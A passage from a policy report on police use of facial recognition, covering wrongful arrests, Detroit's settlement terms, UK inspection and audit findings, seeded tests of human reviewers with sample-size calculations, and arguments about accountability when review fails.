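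Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts, because they include only people whose cases reached a court or a journalist. That can take years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public almost five years later. Others may never appear in the counts because they pleaded guilty. In ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor said people often face heavy pressure to plead guilty after a match and a line-up.

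Calculating a rate would also require the number of arrests that followed a match, and American police publish no national total. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be an alarming rate among 1,000 arrests but a much lower one among a million.

The list is more useful for showing which step failed. According to the complaint, in more than half of the 15 cases a witness viewing a line-up picked the person the software had wrongly suggested. Agencies can act on that finding without knowing the error rate.

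### The Detroit settlement

Detroit accounts for three of the known cases. One of them, the arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020, led to a settlement in June 2024 in which the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the main terms:

- Police may not hold a line-up because of a match unless they also have independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
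- A match and a line-up identification together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must approve the request.
- A line-up may not use the photograph that the search returned. Witnesses must see one picture at a time and state how confident they are, and nobody may tell them about the match.
- Staff must record the quality of the probe and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but did not come up. If prosecutors charge anyone, they receive these forms.
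- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors about any with no independent evidence.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The first two terms do the most to prevent a repeat of Williams's case. Using a different photograph helps less, because a lookalike usually resembles the culprit in other pictures too. The question about missing photographs is a clever addition because it would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence photograph, which the search did not return.

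Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The settlement cannot explain the whole decline, because searches had already fallen from 136 in 2021, and the police chief had announced in August 2023 that officers would need evidence besides the match. The settlement's requirements may still have discouraged detectives from running searches, since a match is less useful if they also have to find other evidence.

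These numbers don't show whether the rules work. There is no published comparison with the share of searches that produced leads before 2024, and nine searches would be too few for a reliable comparison. No wrongful arrest made in Detroit since the settlement has become public, but given the delays in other cases, it may be too early to know. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, welcomes the decline and wants police to use the technology only as "the last resort".

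### What police could lose

Police argue that such rules make them give up useful leads. British forces made a similar complaint in 2024, when a higher threshold reduced the number of matches they received. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office describes facial recognition as "just one tool in a large toolbox" and says its detectives use every available resource to solve cases.

Requiring independent evidence will probably let some guilty people escape. A robbery may leave police with only a video and one witness. Under Detroit's rules, a detective who gets a match cannot show the witness that person's photograph without other evidence. The detective may also lack the legal grounds to search the person's phone, which could settle whether that person was the robber.

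But a line-up adds little in such a case if its likelihood ratio is close to 1.5. Under the rules, the detective can also follow up the match in other ways and look for records of the crime itself, such as the food order in Dillon's case or the dating app account. This takes more work, so a force with few detectives may drop cases that it could have solved. That is a reason to reserve searches for serious crimes, where police can spare the time for the extra work.

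American courts may require some corroboration whatever a department's policy says. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against a detective who, he alleges, had him arrested for cheque fraud on the basis of a match alone. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). That would not have helped Dillon or Richardson if a court accepted a line-up as corroboration, so a rule has to define the term. It could read:

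Before police act on a match by arresting a person or showing their photograph to a witness, they must have evidence that links the person to the event and does not depend on appearance. A second comparison of the pictures, a line-up identification or a criminal record does not count. The investigator must check where the person was at the time, as far as possible without an arrest. Any warrant application must include the probe image, the candidate list and all evidence that points away from the person.

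In published accounts of the five arrests detailed here, police name no evidence that would meet this standard. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says it had "other information" about Richardson but has not said what it was.

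## Checking that testing and review work in practice

A form can have two reviewers' signatures and a note about corroboration even if nobody looked at the faces. To find out what happened, an overseer such as a regulator or a police force's own auditor needs detailed records and tests with known answers. When inspectors examined police searches in England and Wales in 2026, most forces could not show that they had done even the basic file checks.

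### What to record

Software should create most of the log as staff work, because people who fill in a form afterwards tend to describe the procedure they were supposed to follow.

| Record | What an overseer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every search, including repeats and searches that found nothing | Whether staff kept searching until they got a match |
| The probe, software version and threshold | Whether the agency used the version and settings that passed its test |
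| The candidates shown, in order, with their scores | Whether reviewers favoured the top of the list, and whom a stricter threshold would have left out |
| Each reviewer's answer on each candidate, and the time taken | Whether anyone answered too fast to have looked, or after seeing a colleague's answer |
| Rejected candidates | Whether investigators pursued them anyway |
| What investigators did next, and on what evidence | Whether they had corroboration before they acted |
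| The later outcome, and how anyone established it | How many confirmed matches proved wrong |

Review times reveal only the crudest failures. Nobody can compare ten faces in two seconds, but a long review time does not show that the reviewer was careful, because they may have left the images on the screen during lunch.

Case outcomes also give an incomplete record of errors. Police seldom follow up rejected candidates, so correct matches that reviewers discard usually go unnoticed. A false match is discovered only if somebody clears the suspect, and a guilty plea doesn't prove that a match was right. An overseer can fill part of this gap by having a separate team check a random sample of confirmed matches against evidence that doesn't depend on appearance.

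The log also poses a privacy risk because it contains the names of innocent people whom the software suggested and reviewers rejected. Auditors, unlike investigators, need those names, but the agency should delete them once the audit is over.

### Why a rejection rate proves little

The share of results that an agency's reviewers reject depends heavily on how many were false to begin with, which limits its value as evidence that the reviewers don't simply approve everything. In an experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers judging the hardest pairs accepted 67 per cent of true matches and 21 per cent of false ones. A reviewer with the same acceptance rates would reject 35 per cent of 1,000 results if 50 were false, and 74 per cent if 900 were.

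Someone who never opened the images could also reject 74 per cent by choosing at random. With 900 false results, the reviewer and the person choosing at random would each pass 256 names to investigators. The reviewer's names would include 67 correct matches, and the other person's about 26.

A low rejection rate doesn't prove negligence. If one live alert in 200 is false, as in London, an officer who made no mistakes would reject only one in 200, while a careless officer might reject none.

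### Seeded cases

A seeded case is one whose answer the overseer already knows, mixed into a reviewer's normal work. Airport security uses the same idea when software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag. For face searches, an overseer could use volunteers filmed on the agency's own cameras, as in the operational test described earlier:

1. Search for some of the volunteers in a copy of the database that does not contain them. Every candidate is then a false match that the agency's own software produced.
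2. Add photographs of the other volunteers to the copy before searching for them, to produce true matches.
3. Put the results in the reviewers' usual queue, with nothing to distinguish them from real cases.
4. Stop every seeded result before it reaches an investigator.
5. Count the shares of false and true matches that reviewers accept.

The seeded results need to be stopped because the false candidates are real people with police records, and failing to stop one could start an investigation into that person. Counting true matches as well prevents a reviewer from passing the test by rejecting everyone.

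Ten seeded false matches are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches would accept all ten about once in ten million times, so one who does accept them all is almost certainly not examining them.

Measuring how good a reviewer is takes far more. If *p* is the expected share of false matches that a reviewer misses and *e* is the margin of error, the number of seeded false matches needed for 95 per cent confidence is:

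n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Estimating a miss rate of 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, requires a sample of about 246 (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025).

| Margin of error around a 20% miss rate | Seeded false matches needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 |
| 5 points | 246 |
| 2 points | 1,537 |

If one case in 20 were a seeded false match, a reviewer would have to check nearly 5,000 cases to see 246 seeded ones. A reviewer who missed six of 30 seeded matches could have a true miss rate from about 10 to 37 per cent. That range is too wide to rank reviewers, so an agency should use small samples to find people who need help and pool the results to measure the team.

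Pooling reviewers' results requires more seeds, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If ten reviewers each judge *m* seeds and the correlation between one reviewer's results is *r*, the team needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many seeds. With about 25 seeds each and a correlation of 0.05, the team needs 2.2 times as many, or about 540. A small force could not reach that number in a reasonable time, which is a good argument for a national programme that supplies the cases.

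Seeded results also make the rejection rate useful. Suppose reviewers accept a share *a* of seeded true matches and *f* of seeded false ones, and accept a share *A* of real results. If the seeds are about as hard as real cases, then:

share of real results that were false before review = (a − A) / (a − f)

If reviewers approve 67 per cent of true matches (*a*), 21 per cent of false matches (*f*) and 30 per cent of all matches (*A*), then about 80 per cent of the matches they reviewed were false. False matches make up 0.21 × 0.80 / 0.30, or about 56 per cent, of those sent to investigators. An overseer can calculate this before any wrongful arrest occurs.

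### The 2026 inspection

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to review retrospective facial recognition after the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the national software. The Home Office wanted to know how well the police's precautions worked, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and also used national audit figures. They did not visit Thames Valley Police, which had arrested Alvi Choudhury that January.

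The inspectors reported in November that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and that some didn't know they had to. In a few cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors visited eight organisations, which is enough to establish that this happens but not how often across the country.

Less experienced investigators often understood the technology's limits less well, according to LBC, and Biometric Update reports that they were also more likely to request searches. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* links the problem to uneven training and to forces that rely on limited national guidance and have no detailed policy of their own.

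National rules require each force to audit 1 per cent of its search records. The National Police Chiefs' Council collected the returns, which LBC summarises:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the Police National Database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

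The figures add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales, so the categories probably don't overlap. If so, 12 forces, not just two, did at least what the rules require, and the other 31 could not show that they had.

The 1 per cent rule is also badly designed for small forces. Some forces made fewer than 1,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, so they would audit ten files at most. Even if a quarter of a force's files were faulty, a random audit of ten would find no faults about 6 per cent of the time. Two forces made more than 25,000 requests each, so they would audit at least 250 files, enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects only 1.2 per cent of files. A minimum number of files per force would work better than a percentage.

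The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Certainty may be impossible in a single case, because fair software also returns lookalikes. With good logs, however, an overseer could estimate the bias's contribution. The overseer could look up the match score of each person wrongly arrested and count how many would have stayed off the candidate list at the higher threshold that police chiefs briefly adopted in 2024. The overseer could also compare false match rates between groups. If one group's rate is five times another's in otherwise similar searches, 80 per cent of the first group's false matches would not have occurred at the second group's rate.

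Forces also "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the searches, Biometric Update reports, although the inspectorate considers the technology valuable when police use it properly. Police Scotland's 4,006 searches in 2023–24 produced 81 leads, or about 2 per cent, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025). In England and Wales, about three-quarters of searches return a possible match, but that figure counts what the software lists before human review, so a force that publishes only this figure doesn't show how useful its searches are.

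The inspectors made 16 recommendations. By the end of June 2027, every force should have a policy and national bodies should have reviewed the audit rules. By the end of 2027, the chiefs' council should have specified what information forces must collect. The council's lead for the database, Amanda Blakeman, says work on training, oversight and performance monitoring has begun.

### What database users know

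The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database alongside the inspection. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this.

Only 13 per cent of eligible users answered. With 779 answers, chance could move the share who were wrong or unsure, about a third, by around 3 percentage points, but the 87 per cent who did not answer add much more uncertainty. If all of them understood the rule, only 4 per cent of eligible users would be wrong or unsure, and if none did, 91 per cent would be. Both extremes are unlikely. People interested in the technology may have been more willing to answer, in which case the true share is probably above a third. Investigators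 who receive matches without using the database themselves may know even less, since most of the guidance and training is for its operators.

A short compulsory quiz at login would prevent missing answers, but it would still measure only knowledge, and an officer who knows the rule may ignore it.

### The data protection regulator's audits

The ICO completed five audits of police facial recognition between 2025 and 2026, one of them covering two forces. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports 107 recommendations and finds that compliance was generally better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. The police accepted 93 recommendations fully and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update. The ICO rated Greater Manchester Police only "limited" for retrospective searches because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff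 roles. The force had run 5,290 searches of that database in 2023–24, by the Scottish commissioner's count.

South Wales and Gwent police did much better, receiving the top rating for both kinds of search. The auditors read policies, interviewed selected staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) praises the forces for assessing every retrospective search afterwards and reporting the statistics to senior staff. Its published criticisms concern retention periods, version numbers and overdue reviews of documents. The auditors also made two high-priority recommendations, but Computer Weekly points out that the summary doesn't disclose what any of the recommendations were.

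A high rating of this kind is not evidence that reviewers can recognise a lookalike. The regulator says its audits examine governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology" (ICO, 2025). An auditor could run a seeded test while on site inspecting records.

### What American overseers can see

In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems owned by others, such as a state or a company. Only one knew which outside systems its staff were using. An agency without this information cannot test the software or check the reviews, because it doesn't know that the searches took place.

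The office told 13 agencies to track this use and then assess the risks. The FBI had a tracking policy by August 2022 but did not supply its risk assessments until June 2025. As of March 2026, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had neither a working tracking system nor a risk assessment. Both had been waiting for a final Justice Department policy, which the department put on hold. The office closes a recommendation once an agency produces a suitable policy or assessment, so a closed recommendation doesn't show that the agency's reviewers catch false matches.

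Journalists have done some of the work of overseeing local police. In January 2025, the Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The Post could study only departments that kept detailed records and released them, so its figures can't give a national rate, and departments that keep no records may do worse.

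### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules on human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that they let agencies use risky tools as long as a person supervises them, although research shows that people do this badly, deferring to wrong answers and overruling correct ones. In his view, the promise of supervision makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to the person operating it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites Green for the warning that the mere presence of overseers can create an "illusion of control".

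Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of review works. The public or its representatives would then examine the evidence and decide whether to approve the tool.

Imperfect review still removes many errors. Even untrained volunteers caught most of the hardest false matches, and trained staff working separately could do better. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) describes the mistake of rejecting a flawed option because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. If police are going to use the software anyway, abolishing imperfect review would expose more innocent people to suspicion. But the paper also criticises people who point out a machine's weaknesses and call for human oversight without examining the weaknesses of humans. Green makes much the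 same complaint.

Human review can also lead to more errors if an agency lowers its match threshold because a person will check the results. In the British test of the Cognitec software, 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match in 2 cases at a threshold of 0.85 and in 27 at 0.80. If each of those 27 returned one wrong person and reviewers rejected 79 per cent of them, as the volunteers did, nearly six would remain, about three times as many as the stricter setting would produce without review. British police took the risk of increasing errors in this way when they lowered their threshold again in 2024.

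The better comparison, then, is between the whole procedure and the realistic alternatives, including a stricter setting and no search. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a suitable standard by defining oversight as effective when it reduces risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cautions that regulators find it difficult to turn such standards into tests. For many decisions that is true, since nobody can know for certain whether a judge should have granted bail. Face comparison is easier to test because each pair has a correct answer, so Green's demand for proof is reasonable here. A rule could read, with figures that are only examples:

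Before an agency acts on matches, an outside body must test the agency's complete review procedure with seeded cases. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the share of false matches that the procedure confirms must not exceed 10 per cent. The outside body must also publish the share of true matches that the procedure confirms. The agency must repeat the test every year and stop acting on matches if the procedure fails.

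A procedure tested on 246 independent seeded false matches would pass if it confirmed no more than 16. An agency could take the test using retired cases and volunteers before its first real search, so it would not have to put anyone at risk to gather the evidence.

### Who answers when review fails

When an identification is wrong, the last person to review the images is the easiest to blame. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites work by Madeleine Elish on overseers who become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fairer test of responsibility, which traces a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. It also warns that people who must approve every decision end up approving them without scrutiny when the volume is high. A reviewer with a blurred probe image, a ranked list and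 a few seconds per face has little influence compared with the manager who designed the job.

On that test, responsibility should follow control:

- The reviewer answers for confirming a match without looking, or for recording an answer they don't believe.
- The agency's head answers for untrained reviewers, excessive workloads and missing logs.
- Whoever sets the threshold answers for the number of false matches it lets through.
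- The investigator answers for acting without corroboration.
- The supplier answers for inaccurate test claims and for changes it didn't disclose.

In practice, the person wrongly arrested has to find someone to hold to account. Angela Lipps went to court, and Alvi Choudhury has filed a complaint against Thames Valley Police, according to Wilding and Booth. The force says its officers, not the software, made the decision to arrest him, but denies that they acted unlawfully. By its account, nobody has to do more than apologise for the mistake.

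The British government plans an oversight body that could pause deployments, and police would have to show evidence from independent tests for bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Pausing a deployment can prevent further errors but doesn't compensate people already harmed. In a response to the government's consultation, Gikay (2026) proposes a single route for complaints and redress. That would help only people who know that a match led police to them, so police should have to tell everyone they arrest after a facial recognition search that they used one.

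Choudhury also wants police to publish the number of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. Officers took a new photograph of him in January, and he fears it will lead to another wrongful arrest. Redress for a false match should therefore include deleting any photographs police took because of the match.
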